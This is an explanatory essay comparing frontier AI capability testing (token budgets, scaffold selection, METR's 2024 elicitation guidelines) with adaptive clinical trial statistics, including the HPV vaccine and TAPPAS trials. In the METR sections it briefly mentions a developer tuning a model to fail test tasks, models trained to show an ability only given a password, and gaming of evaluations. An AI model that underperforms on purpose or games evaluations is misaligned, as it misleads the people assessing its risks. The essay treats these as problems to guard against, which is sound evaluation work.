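An AI test can be too small because the model runs out of tokens before it finishes. Until late 2025 this seemed a minor problem in cybersecurity testing, because many models got stuck early and extra tokens mostly added cost. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security firm Irregular then gave models from November 2025 and earlier much larger token budgets than usual. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A test capped at 10 million tokens would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' ability.

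AISI researchers then ran a broader study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). They tested three generations of models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, the newest released in March 2026, on five benchmarks. They used the same scaffold throughout and gave each model ten attempts per task. When a conversation grew too long, the software replaced the early part with a summary so that the model could continue. The model could submit an answer, keep working and submit again. In half the attempts, the software told the model whether each answer was right, and in the other half it confirmed only that it had saved the answer.

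| Benchmark | Type of task | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
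| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in software engineering were small partly because evaluators already allow millions of tokens for these tasks. On HealthBench, by contrast, the budget grew more than 600-fold, but all six models had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, suggests that extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an attack, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent. McFadyen and colleagues also acknowledge that the automated grader or their scaffold may have held the scores down.

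The scoring method is generous because it counts an attempt as a success if any of its submissions is correct, so a curve of score against tokens can never fall. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain averaged 15.5 points when the model was told whether its answers were right and 8.3 when it was not. The higher figure is realistic for a hacker, who can see whether a break-in has worked, but less so for someone asking a question whose answer nobody knows. The FrontierMath result rests on only twelve tasks, and the gains differed greatly between models.

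### Time horizons and the speed of progress

AISI argues that evaluators should treat capability as a curve over the compute budget instead of a single number. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the final score is a lower bound on capability.

Many of the tasks that a low token budget cuts off would take a person a long time. Across AISI's cyber tasks and METR's software tasks, the fewest tokens used in any successful run rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would need. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens and an hour-long task took millions, and the trend implies billions for a week of work. One of AISI's tests, The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

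For the strongest models in AISI's cyber data, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the estimated time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. AISI defines the time horizon here as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time.

Newer models gained more from the larger budgets than older ones, so progress also appeared faster at those budgets. For models released over the previous year, the trend in the best horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. On the logarithmic scale normally used for horizons, a 60% steeper trend would shorten a doubling time of eight months to five. The newest model in the data dates from April 2026, and if the pattern has continued, a 2.5-million-token test understates later models' horizons by even more.

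A low cap can help by keeping models from solving nearly every task. If a model does solve nearly all of them, the tester cannot estimate its horizon or distinguish it from a stronger model. METR quotes an AISI post that gives this as a reason for keeping the 2.5-million-token cap. Testers who raise the budget therefore need harder tasks.

### A rule for raising the budget

AISI is working to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model's reach, meaning the hardest tasks it can solve, has stopped rising with more compute. Below such a budget, a failure might only mean that the model needed more tokens. AISI has not yet set out a full procedure, so the following rule is an inference from its aim:

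1. Before the first scored run, the testers fix the tasks, the scaffold, the number of attempts, the feedback the model receives and a maximum budget.
2. They choose a starting budget that suits the longest task, judging by the time a skilled person would need.
3. They double the budget and let unfinished attempts continue. If the score rises by at least 0.3 percentage points, they double it again.
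4. They stop after two doublings in a row that each add less than 0.3 points, or when they reach the maximum.
5. They publish the whole curve, and if it was still rising at the maximum, they call the final score a lower bound.

The figure of 0.3 points comes from McFadyen and colleagues, who describe a curve as nearly flat if it is rising by less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens:

$$g = \frac{y(b) - y(b/2)}{\log_{10} 2} < 1$$

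Here y(b) is the percentage score at budget b. They used this to describe finished curves, but it would be a fragile stopping rule in a small test. Two late successes would make the curve count as rising in a test with 100 tasks and five attempts at each, and one would be enough with FrontierMath's twelve tasks.

The opposite mistake is more worrying. Suppose that doubling the budget would turn one more attempt in a hundred into a success. If attempts are independent, a test with 500 attempts has about a 4% chance of looking flat anyway, while a test with 60 has a 55% chance. Requiring two flat doublings reduces this risk, but testers should still simulate the rule on their own set of tasks. They could then introduce it in the stages that AISI's *Optimal stopping* recommends for Pilditch's software, first on finished evaluations, then alongside full runs, and only then to stop tests for real.

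A curve can also be flat at low scores. In The Last Ones, where the score counts how many of 32 steps a model completes, the oldest model tested levelled off at a low score and the newest at a high one. If only complete attacks had counted, every model would have scored zero at 5, 10 and 20 million tokens, and a rule that began at 5 million would have ended the test before any model could succeed. The starting budget therefore has to suit the length of the task, and partial credit is useful when the task is very long.

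In some areas the curve may not flatten at any affordable budget. All ten models on AISI's suite of shorter cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same amount to the success rate, while the cost of each attempt can also double. The test then ends only when it reaches the maximum budget, so testers need a reason for choosing that maximum. Attempts at 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average, which a criminal group could easily afford. Irregular proposes finding the budget with the lowest cost per success. That is a sensible way to judge whether an attack would be profitable, but an attacker determined to get into one particular network may be willing to spend far more.

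The rule also covers only the use of tokens to lengthen a single attempt. HealthBench scores looked flat as a single attempt got longer, but when McFadyen and colleagues divided the benchmark's 10 million tokens among ten separate attempts, the share of cases with at least one answer above a fixed score rose from 50% to 78%. A user would still have to recognise a good answer among the ten.

Testers may be able to decide whether to raise the token budget without looking at the score. A test of one model has no equivalent of a pooled look, but testers might instead count the attempts that run out of tokens. In McFadyen and colleagues' runs without feedback, 34% of TerminalBench attempts used the whole budget, and all six models were still improving on that benchmark. No HealthBench attempt used the whole budget, and all six models had levelled off there. The other three benchmarks fell in between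 on both measures. This evidence covers only five benchmarks, and the count depends on when the software ends an attempt for repeating itself. Still, testers could raise the budget whenever more than, say, 5% of attempts run out, and not look at the scores until the end.

### More patients and more tokens

Going from 400 to 450 patients reduces the standard error of a trial's estimate by about 6% but doesn't change the drug's true effect. A larger token budget instead changes the true score that the testers are estimating, without making the estimate more precise. A model that solves half of 100 tasks in one attempt each has a standard error of about five points, whether the budget is 1 million tokens or 10 million.

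The true counterpart of the eliprodil review is adding tasks or attempts while the token budget stays fixed. Pilditch's stopping software does the reverse, reducing the number of attempts, but the same arithmetic applies. Within each type of scoring, it generally needed the most attempts when a model's score was in the middle of the range, just as the trial in the worked example needed more patients as the recovery rate moved towards a half.

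Raising the budget is closer to changing the estimand midway, which ICH accepts only if the plan fully specifies every candidate estimand from the start. Testers can meet that condition by making the estimand the whole curve of score against token budget, up to a stated maximum. A larger budget then extends the measured part of the curve, and the results at smaller budgets still stand. They cannot plan to report the score at 2 million tokens and then publish the score at 50 million under the same name.

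Capability tests and clinical trials also carry opposite risks of error. A patient who recovers might have recovered anyway, so a team that enlarges a trial after a weak result can easily mistake luck for a benefit. A model that breaks into a test network with 50 million tokens has shown that it can do so at that budget, even if the testers raised the budget because they were unhappy with the earlier score. A fluke is still possible, which is why McFadyen and colleagues count a task as within reach only if at least two attempts succeed. The greater danger is that a team stops at a budget where the score happens to be reassuring, and the rule for continuing matters most for preventing this.

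Comparisons between models need more care, because if testers extend the budget for only one model, the difference in scores partly reflects the difference in budgets. McFadyen and colleagues therefore recommend comparing models across a wide range of equal budgets.

Reading the whole curve from one long attempt also assumes that the model works the same way whatever its token limit. METR points out that people plan differently when they have a week for a job than when they have a day, and that a model that knows its budget may do the same. If so, the first 2 million tokens of a 50-million-token attempt could understate what the model would achieve with a limit of 2 million. Testers could check this by running some separate attempts at the lower limit, and they should state in the plan what they will tell the model about its budget.

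## Choosing a dose and choosing a scaffold: the nine-valent HPV vaccine trial and METR's guidelines

Some adaptive trials start with several versions of a treatment and carry one forward, much as an AI tester tries several scaffolds and keeps the best. One of FDA's examples is Merck's trial of a vaccine against nine types of human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cervical cancer. Merck's older vaccine, Gardasil, covers four types that account for about 70% of cervical cancers. Adding five types could raise that figure to about 90%, as Chen, Luxembourg and Gesser explain in *A seamless Phase IIB/III adaptive outcome trial* (2014).

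Merck still had to decide how much of each viral protein to put in the new vaccine. In the first stage, which began in September 2007, it randomly assigned 1,242 women aged 16 to 26 to one of three doses or to Gardasil.

| Vaccine | Protein for HPV type 16 (micrograms) | Protein for each of the five new types (micrograms) | Women assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| New vaccine, low dose | 40 | 20 | 315 |
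| New vaccine, middle dose | 60 | 20 | 307 |
| New vaccine, high dose | 80 | 30 | 310 |
| Gardasil | 40 | none | 310 |

Each woman was due three injections over six months. Cervical cancer takes years to develop, so the interim analysis relied on safety data and on antibody levels four weeks after the second injection. Committees inside and outside Merck reviewed the results and chose the middle dose. They do not seem to have simply picked the dose with the strongest response. In a review for FDA by the statistician Lihan Yan, average antibody levels four weeks after the second injection were slightly higher with the high dose than with the middle dose for eight of the nine types, although the two doses' figures come from different versions of the laboratory test.

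In the second stage, Merck enrolled about 13,000 more women and assigned half to the middle dose and half to Gardasil. The 617 women who had received either of these in the first stage also counted towards the final result. They made up 4% of the 14,215 women in the efficacy study but contributed about 10% of the follow-up time, because they had started earlier. The Merck staff running the trial did not see the first-stage results by group, or which vaccine each woman had received, while the dose was being selected, so these women could stay in the trial without compromising its blinding.

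The main outcome was cancer or a high-grade precancerous lesion caused by one of the five new types. The analysis was due after 30 cases, and success required the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for efficacy to be above 25%. Each group had about 6,000 women. There were 30 cases in the Gardasil group and one in the new vaccine group, for an efficacy of 96.7% (95% confidence interval 80.9% to 99.8%).

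These figures cover women who had all three injections and showed no sign of infection with the relevant virus type up to month seven. Among nearly all the women who had at least one injection, including those who already carried the virus, there were 129 cases with the new vaccine and 155 with Gardasil, a reduction of 16.5% with a confidence interval that included zero. The vaccine prevents infections but does not cure them, so the smaller reduction in this group makes sense. Merck had named the first population as the primary one in advance, so it could not have chosen that population after seeing which gave the better result.

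### Correcting for the choice of dose

Merck tested efficacy at the usual 2.5% level and did not correct for having chosen among three doses. ICH warns that choosing the option with the best interim results tends to exaggerate its effect, even when the interim outcome only predicts the main one. Antibodies are such an outcome, since they are expected to predict protection.

In this trial the problem was negligible. If the new vaccine had prevented only 25% of the cases seen with Gardasil, the chance of finding at most one of the 31 cases in its group would have been less than one in a million. The result would easily have stayed significant with the significance level divided by three. It would also have stayed significant with the level divided by seven, the number of candidate vaccines that Merck compared with Gardasil across three trials, according to the systematic review *Human papillomavirus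 9-valent vaccine for cancer prevention*.

Dividing the significance level by the number of doses limits the Type I error however the committee chooses a dose, provided that the rest of the trial goes as planned. If the committee may also change the size of the second stage, the team needs a more flexible method, such as a combination test. The statistician calculates separate p-values for the first-stage patients (p₁) and the second-stage patients (p₂), then combines them with a formula that the team chose before the trial.

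Fisher's product test multiplies them. At the 2.5% level, the trial succeeds if the product is at most 0.0038. To see where this number comes from, suppose that the drug is useless, so that each p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The product is at most c if p₁ is at most c, or if p₁ has some larger value u and p₂ is at most c/u. The total probability is

$$P(p_1 p_2 \leq c) = c + \int_c^1 \frac{c}{u}\,du = c\,(1 - \ln c)$$

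which equals 0.025 when c is 0.0038. A trial with p-values of 0.10 and 0.03 has a product of 0.003 and succeeds, although neither stage would have succeeded alone.

The inverse-normal method converts each p-value into a z value and adds the two with fixed weights, like the earlier correction for enlarging a trial:

$$Z = w_1\,\Phi^{-1}(1-p_1) + w_2\,\Phi^{-1}(1-p_2), \qquad w_1^2 + w_2^2 = 1$$

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a z value, so a p-value of 0.025 becomes 1.96. The table shows how strong the second-stage result has to be under each method.

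| First-stage p-value | Largest second-stage p-value that succeeds, Fisher | Largest second-stage p-value that succeeds, inverse-normal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | any | 0.49 |
| 0.03 | 0.127 | 0.186 |
| 0.10 | 0.038 | 0.068 |
| 0.30 | 0.013 | 0.012 |
| 0.50 | 0.008 | 0.003 |

Fisher's test reaches significance more easily when the result from one stage is very strong and the other is weak, while the inverse-normal method does so more easily when both are moderately strong, which a team would expect if the drug works about equally well throughout.

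Both methods require p₂ to come from new patients. In a trial like Merck's, doctors follow the first-stage women for years, and a woman's early antibody level may predict whether she later falls ill. Her illness must therefore count toward p₁, even if it occurs long after the interim analysis.

### Closed testing across doses

A combination test accounts for the two stages but not for the choice among several doses. If three doses are useless, the best-looking one will have a misleadingly low p₁ by chance. Closed testing corrects for this by requiring more rejections. To claim that the middle dose works, the team must reject the hypothesis that it does nothing and every joint hypothesis that includes it: that the low and middle doses both do nothing, that the middle and high doses both do nothing, and that all three do nothing.

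Suppose the first-stage p-values are 0.20 for the low dose, 0.03 for the middle dose and 0.02 for the high dose. The committee chooses the middle dose because the high dose caused more fevers, and the middle dose's second-stage p-value is 0.01. For each joint hypothesis, the statistician can take the smallest first-stage p-value among its doses and multiply it by the number of doses in that hypothesis. Only the middle dose has second-stage data, so p₂ is 0.01 every time.

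| Hypothesis: these doses do nothing | First-stage p-value | Product with 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Middle | 0.03 | 0.0003 |
| Low and middle | 2 × 0.03 = 0.06 | 0.0006 |
| Middle and high | 2 × 0.02 = 0.04 | 0.0004 |
| Low, middle and high | 3 × 0.02 = 0.06 | 0.0006 |

Every product is below 0.0038, so the team can claim that the middle dose works. Any second-stage p-value up to about 0.063 would have supported that claim. If the middle dose had been the only candidate, the limit would have been 0.127, so having three candidates halved it.

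This procedure limits the error rate no matter which doses are useless. Suppose the low dose works but the middle and high doses do nothing. The team can falsely claim that either of those two works only if it rejects the joint hypothesis that neither does. Because that hypothesis is true, the combination test rejects it in at most 2.5% of trials.

### When the committee departs from the rule

Combination tests remain valid even if the committee ignores the planned selection rule. If a dose is useless, its results in new patients depend only on chance, however the committee chose it. The closed test already accounts for the possibility that the committee chose the luckiest dose from the first stage. The committee can therefore react to an unexpected side effect without invalidating the test. The candidate doses and the combination formula have to stay fixed. For example, a team that chose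 Fisher's test after seeing a p₁ of 0.003 would have guaranteed success.

*Comparison of Adaptive Seamless Phase 2/3 Designs with Dose Selection* (Jin, 2024) compared methods of this kind by simulating trials with four doses and a control group, with an interim analysis after 40% of the data. With an inverse-normal method, the Type I error was 1.6% when the dose that ranked highest in the first stage was taken forward and 0.1% when the lowest was. Power fell from 85% to 52%, because a lower-ranked dose brings weaker first-stage data to the final test. A method based on conditional error had higher power, which fell from 90% to 72%, and its Type I error never exceeded 2.5%. This method calculates the chance of a false success that remained under the original plan, given the first-stage results, and sets the second stage's error rate to that value. In these simulations, departing from the selection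 rule kept the Type I error under control but could greatly reduce power.

ICH wants the anticipated rule in the plan even when the statistical method allows departures from it. Without one, the committee may not understand its task, and the sponsor cannot simulate the trial's power or its chance of choosing the better dose. An interim analysis that comes too early, for instance, may be so imprecise that the committee picks the worse dose. Sponsors should discuss the rule in detail with the committee beforehand. If the statistical method depends on following the rule exactly, sponsors should explain in the protocol how important that is. If completely unforeseen circumstances arise, FDA advises sponsors to discuss possible design changes with the agency as soon as possible.

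Planned criteria can also include factors other than efficacy. Jin describes the ADVENT trial, which compared three doses of crofelemer, a treatment for diarrhoea in people with HIV, against a placebo. The criteria covered efficacy and safety, and the lowest of the three doses went forward. ADVENT was the first trial with this type of design to lead to an FDA approval.

AI testers might want the same freedom, such as rejecting the top-scoring scaffold because its transcripts show that the model found the answers online. A combination test would allow that if the testers had fixed the list of scaffolds before the first run. Adding an unlisted scaffold is a different kind of change.

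### How much the best of five scaffolds exaggerates

Suppose that a tester has five scaffolds, and that a model passes 30% of tasks with each of them. The tester tries each scaffold on 100 tasks, with a separate set of tasks for each. A single score has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{100}} \approx 0.046$$

or 4.6 percentage points. The highest of five independent scores averages about 1.16 standard errors above the true value, so the best score will average about 35%. If a capability threshold stood at 35%, one scaffold would reach it by luck about 16% of the time, and at least one of the five would do so about 59% of the time.

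| Scaffolds tried | Average best score, 100 tasks each | Average best score, 400 tasks each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 32.6% | 31.3% |
| 5 | 35.3% | 32.7% |
| 10 | 37.1% | 33.5% |
| 20 | 38.6% | 34.3% |

The bias is smaller if all the scaffolds attempt the same tasks, because an easy set then raises every score together. It is also smaller if the scaffolds really differ. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for AI systems that repeatedly test changes to themselves and keep the best. If the tasks used for the selection are fresh, the best-looking of K candidates overstates its true gain by an average of

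$$(1 - h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K$$

Here σ is the spread of the measured gains, κ_K is how far the highest of K random draws lies above the average, in units of σ (1.16 for five), and h² is the share of the variance in measured gains that comes from real differences between scaffolds. With five identical scaffolds, h² is zero and the formula gives the 5.3 points in the table. If the true pass rates also varied by about 4.6 points, h² would be one half. The chosen scaffold's true pass rate would then be about 3.8 points above the average scaffold's, and its score would overstate that true rate by about the same amount.

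Small improvements made one at a time have a similar problem. Suppose a change to the prompt lowers the true pass rate by three points, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of three points. The tester keeps the change only if the score goes up, which happens about 16% of the time. In those cases, by the paper's calculation, the measured effect is about 4.6 points too high on average, so the tester records an average gain of about 1.6 points from a harmful change.

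In a safety test, this inflation is at least an error on the cautious side. But its size depends on how many scaffolds the testers tried and how few tasks they used, so they cannot rely on it to make up for poor elicitation. It also distorts comparisons, because a new model may appear better than an old one only because its testers tried twenty scaffolds instead of five.

Testers also need to decide which error to remove. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, distinguishes two: the gap between the winner's estimate and the winner's true value, and the gap between that estimate and the true value of the best option. Retesting the chosen scaffold on new tasks removes the bias in its score, but the tester may still have chosen the wrong scaffold. If two scaffolds have true pass rates of 30% and 36% and each is tested on 100 separate tasks, the worse one will score higher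 about 18% of the time. A safety evaluator who wants to know the model's full ability should therefore treat the chosen scaffold's score as a lower bound, even when it is unbiased.

### A correction for AI benchmarks

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, developed a correction for testers who search automatically for better prompts or programs. Their method, SIREN, starts when the search has finished and the tester has frozen a shortlist of candidates. It then takes the following steps:

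1. The tester takes a pool of tasks that played no part in the search and randomly divides it into a scoring part and a held-out part.
2. The scores on the first part set a weight for each candidate, with more weight for higher scores.
3. The tester applies those weights to the candidates' scores on the held-out part.
4. The tester repeats the split several times and averages the results.
5. To find the uncertainty, a computer randomly reweights the tasks many times and records how much the average would change, without repeating the search.

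Each task can be used to choose in some splits and to evaluate in others, but never for both in the same split. Zhang and colleagues proved that with many tasks the resulting confidence intervals have approximately the right coverage, and that a tester can compute valid intervals for several search budgets at once. The proof treats the shortlist as given, so the intervals do not measure how much the result would change if the tester reran the whole search.

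They tested SIREN in simulations and on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam-style questions, with eleven openly available models and two ways of searching for prompts. Reporting the winning prompt's own score could overstate its performance and change the conclusion about whether a tuned prompt beat the default. SIREN's estimates stayed close to the value they were meant to estimate.

A safety evaluator may want a different value. In the main experiments, the weight for a candidate with score s was proportional to eˢ, with scores between 0 and 1, so even large differences in score had little effect on the weights. For two candidates with pass rates of 30% and 50%, the weights would be about 45% and 55%, and the method would report about 41%. An attacker would use the better candidate and succeed half the time. A different setting can put nearly all the weight on the best candidate, but the proof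 does not automatically cover a rule that always picks the top score. Testers who want to measure a model's full ability would need to choose this setting carefully and check it by simulation.

### METR's 2024 guidelines

In 2024, METR, originally called ARC Evals, published guidelines for elicitation, which means bringing out a model's abilities before scoring it. The guidelines are an early attempt to set rules for the open-ended work that SIREN leaves out. The aim was to measure what a model could do after moderate further improvement, without requiring the evaluator to do all of that work. That improvement might come from someone fine-tuning a stolen model, for example, or from thousands of users looking for better prompts. Active elicitation would also make it harder for a developer to adjust a model to fail the particular tasks in the test.

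The evaluator starts with basic fine-tuning and a good scaffold that includes a command line and a way to manage long tasks. They then run the model on the development set, work out why it failed, and sort the failures into three kinds.

| Kind of failure | Meaning | Example | Treatment on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | An easy fix exists that would work on nearly any task | A bug cuts off the instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds | Correct it |
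| Real | No obvious fix exists | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Leave it, after an honest attempt to fix it on the development set |
| Tradeoff | A fix for this task might do harm on others | The model checks its work so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Correct it, or try to fix it on the development set and leave what remains |

After each round of fixes, the evaluator runs the development tasks again and looks for the biggest remaining causes of failure. The loop can end only when the evaluator has dealt with every spurious failure. The evaluator must also have either addressed all the major types of failure, or addressed the top five causes and found that new ones keep appearing.

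This is a stopping rule, but a looser one than those in a trial protocol. One evaluator could divide the same failures into five causes and another into fifteen, and they could spend anywhere from an afternoon to a month on each. An evaluator who hoped for a low score could also choose causes unlikely to matter. A stricter version might fix the number of rounds and working hours in advance and require a second person to rank the causes.

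The evaluator then moves to the test set. If a failure there is spurious, the evaluator may fix the cause and rerun the task, patch the run and let it continue, or count it as a success. These options can give different scores. Suppose a model passes 30 of 100 tasks, and bugs spoiled ten of the failed runs. If the model does about as well on those ten tasks as on the other 90, rerunning them adds about three passes, for a score of 33%. Counting them all as successes gives 40%. Testers would need to state in a registered plan which option they will use.

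Corrections at this stage should not lower the total. If the score falls significantly after evaluators exclude or repeat runs, METR treats it as evidence that someone is gaming the evaluation. This guards against false negatives but can inflate the score, because testers who mistake ordinary failures for bugs and rerun those tasks give the model extra chances to succeed by luck. METR also tells evaluators with several versions of a model or scaffold to use the highest-performing one, which would bring back the best-of-five bias if they chose it using test-set scores.

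A third party can check the work by reading the transcripts. Every failed test run needs a summary of what went wrong. The reviewer confirms that the failure was real or a tradeoff, and that it either did not appear on the development set or remained after the evaluators had done the required work on that set. The reviewer is a little like an independent committee, but checks decisions after they are made instead of making them. This check helps guard against a developer stopping elicitation early, because many simple tool errors in the failed runs would be hard to justify.

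METR also recommended checks on the procedure itself. A much higher score on the development set than on the test set may mean that the evaluators have fitted the scaffold too closely to the development tasks. They should try the procedure on a familiar model, such as GPT-4 at the time, and could also try it on a model trained to show an ability only when given a password. At the end, the evaluators would declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team would later test that claim by trying to find one.

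When METR published the guidelines, it had not yet run a full evaluation this way, and no experiment had shown that failures fall into these three groups. METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". The guidelines are best read as an early proposal, written when models were much weaker. METR has since become better known for estimating time horizons, and it is unclear how closely its testers still follow the 2024 procedure.

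### A held-out test set or a combination test

Merck included the women from its first stage in the final analysis, while METR's final score comes only from the test set. In this respect, METR's method is closer to the older practice of choosing a dose in a small trial and confirming it in a separate, larger one. Separating the two steps avoids the selection bias but leaves the earlier data out of the final result.

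Using only the test set can discard considerable evidence. Suppose that testers want to know whether any of five scaffolds gets a model above a 30% pass rate. They try all five on 100 development tasks, and the model passes 42 with the best one. On a test set of 100 new tasks, it passes 38 with the same scaffold. The test set alone gives a p-value of 0.053, above the 0.025 cutoff, so they cannot conclude that the model's pass rate exceeds 30%.

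Under a combination test, the 42 passes have a p-value of 0.0072, or 0.036 after multiplying by five, the number of scaffolds. The product of 0.036 and 0.053 is about 0.0019, which is below 0.0038, so the same runs now show that the model is above 30%. This could be a good reason to prefer the combination test when tasks are expensive, such as simulated attacks that take an expert 20 hours.

But the calculation works only because the testers fixed the five scaffolds in advance. In METR's loop, testers read the failures, write a new prompt, fix a tool and run the same tasks again. After a month, nobody can say how many scaffolds they have tried or what they would have written if the failures had been different. They therefore have no number to multiply the p-value by, just as there may be no valid correction for an improvised change to a trial. A held-out test set avoids the problem, because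 new tasks give an unbiased score for a frozen scaffold no matter how the testers arrived at it.

The test set is also easier for an outsider to check than a combination test. The outsider needs to know when the testers froze the scaffold, whether they or the model had seen the test tasks before, and how many times they ran the test. For a combination test, the outsider also needs the original list of scaffolds, the formula and a complete record of the development runs. Because the combination test gives a yes-or-no result instead of an estimate, the testers would need a separate method to report an unbiased pass rate.

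A test set can't be reused indefinitely. If the testers use its failures to improve the scaffold, those tasks become development tasks, and the testers need a new set for the next score. The same happens more slowly when a laboratory uses one test set for many models and learns which methods do well on it.

The two methods could be combined by using the vaccine trial's structure for the last part of the evaluation. Testers could improve the scaffolds freely on the development set, then freeze a shortlist of perhaps three. They would try all three on half of the reserved tasks, choose one, and run it on the other half. A combination test with closed testing could then use the results from all the reserved tasks, because testers fixed the shortlist before using any of them. Testers could also consider the transcripts from the first half when choosing a scaffold without making the test invalid.

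All of these calculations guard against claiming an ability that the model lacks. To rule an ability out, testers have to presume that at least one scaffold reaches 30% and show that every scaffold falls short. They then need no correction for the number of scaffolds, but they need enough data on each. A scaffold with a true pass rate of 30% will pass 24 or fewer of 100 tasks about 11% of the time, so a tester who drops a scaffold after a score of 24 has not ruled out a true rate of 30%. Dropping weaker scaffolds early saves money when testers want to show that a model has an ability, but it leaves gaps in the evidence when they want to rule the ability out.

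## Narrowing the population: the TAPPAS cancer trial

A drug may also work in only some patients. If a team tests it on everyone, the patients it doesn't help dilute the average effect, and the trial may miss a real benefit. Enrichment means using some characteristic to choose patients in whom any effect will be easier to detect. The FDA's *Enrichment Strategies for Clinical Trials to Support Determination of Effectiveness* (2019) distinguishes two main kinds, prognostic and predictive, alongside routine ways of reducing random variation.

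### Prognostic and predictive enrichment

Prognostic enrichment selects patients who are likely to have the event the trial counts. Suppose a drug halves the risk of death, from 10% to 5% in a high-risk population and from 1% to 0.5% in a low-risk one. By the sample size formula from the head injury example, the team would need about 430 patients per group in the high-risk population and about 4,700 in the low-risk one. PARADIGM-HF used prognostic enrichment by enrolling people with weak hearts and raised blood levels of a marker of severe heart failure.

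Predictive enrichment selects patients who are likely to respond to the drug. Trastuzumab targets HER2, a protein that about a quarter of breast cancers overproduce. In a trial of women with metastatic cancer of this type, trastuzumab extended survival by about five months. FDA estimates that the gain would have been less than two months if the trial had enrolled everyone with metastatic breast cancer.

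Suppose that a fraction p of patients have the marker, and that the drug's effect in the others is r times as large. A trial of unselected patients then needs more patients than a trial of marker-positive ones, by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{\left(p + (1-p)\,r\right)^2}$$

If a quarter of patients have the marker and the drug does nothing for the rest, a trial that enrols everyone needs 16 times as many patients as an enriched trial, which enrols only those with the marker. If the drug works half as well in the rest, it needs only 2.6 times as many. The enriched trial still has to screen about four people for each one it enrols.

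A characteristic can be both prognostic and predictive. An early trial of enalapril, later the comparison drug in PARADIGM-HF, needed only 253 patients to show a survival benefit because they were so ill that 44% of the placebo group died within six months. The relative benefit was also larger than in later trials of healthier patients, which suggests that severity of illness predicted response as well as risk.

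However, an enriched trial overstates how well the drug would work in unselected patients. The FDA encourages sponsors to include some patients without the marker in most trials that use predictive enrichment, because markers often fail to separate responders from non-responders cleanly. Adaptive enrichment is a compromise for teams that are unsure about the marker. The trial starts with patients both with and without it, and an interim analysis determines whether to restrict further enrolment.

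### The four zones of TAPPAS

Angiosarcoma is an aggressive cancer with about 2,000 new cases a year in the United States and Europe. The TAPPAS trial compared pazopanib, an approved drug, with pazopanib plus TRC105, an experimental antibody. The main outcome was progression-free survival, the time until a patient's cancer grows or the patient dies. The team hoped the combination would raise the median from 4.0 months to 7.27, a hazard ratio of 0.55.

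The evidence for singling out cutaneous (skin) tumours was limited. *An adaptive population enrichment phase III trial of TRC105 and pazopanib* (Mehta, Liu and Theuer, 2019) describes an earlier study that included twelve comparable patients. Four of the six with cutaneous tumours stayed on the combination longer than on their previous chemotherapy, compared with three of the other six. The cancer disappeared for more than two years in two patients, both with cutaneous tumours. These results were a reason to keep the option of narrowing the trial, but a weak reason to exclude everyone else from the start.

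The interim analysis was due after 40 patients had progressed or died, or 30 days after the 120th patient enrolled. It used conditional power, the chance that the final result will be statistically significant given the data so far. If the current trend continues, this is roughly

$$CP = \Phi\left(\frac{z/\sqrt{t} - 1.96}{\sqrt{1-t}}\right)$$

where z is the test statistic so far, t is the fraction of planned events that have occurred, and Φ converts a z value into a probability. The monitoring committee would calculate conditional power for all patients and, if that was low, for cutaneous patients alone, allowing for a larger trial.

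| Zone | Conditional power | Patients to add to the first 120 | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | Above 95% for all patients | 70 of either type | All 190 patients |
| Promising | 30% to 95% for all patients | 220 of either type | All 340 patients |
| Enrichment | Below 30% for all patients, at least 50% for cutaneous | 160 with cutaneous disease | About 220 cutaneous patients |
| Unfavourable | Below 30% for all patients, below 50% for cutaneous | 70 of either type | All 190 patients |

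With 40 of the 95 planned events, the formula gives a promising zone between hazard ratios of about 0.52 and 0.73. It leaves out the trial's correction for testing two populations, but the zone frequencies it predicts closely match those in the simulations by Mehta and colleagues. Even if the drug worked exactly as hoped in all patients, the trial had a 19% chance of falling below 30% conditional power, because 40 events give an imprecise estimate of the hazard ratio.

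Interim results could change only the number and type of patients who enrolled after the first 120. The team planned to follow those 120 until 60 had progressed or died, whatever the interim analysis showed. All of these patients' later results counted towards the first-stage p-value, which let the team use a combination test with closed testing, as in the example of choosing among three doses.

### What the option to narrow costs

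Mehta and colleagues simulated the design 10,000 times under each of several sets of assumptions and compared it with a fixed trial of the same average size. They assumed a hazard ratio of 0.55 for cutaneous patients in every case.

| Hazard ratio in other patients | Power, adaptive | Power, fixed | Chance of the enrichment zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 84% | 92% | 5% |
| 0.65 | 76% | 83% | 9% |
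| 0.75 | 70% | 71% | 14% |
| 0.85 | 64% | 58% | 19% |
| 1.00 | 58% | 40% | 27% |

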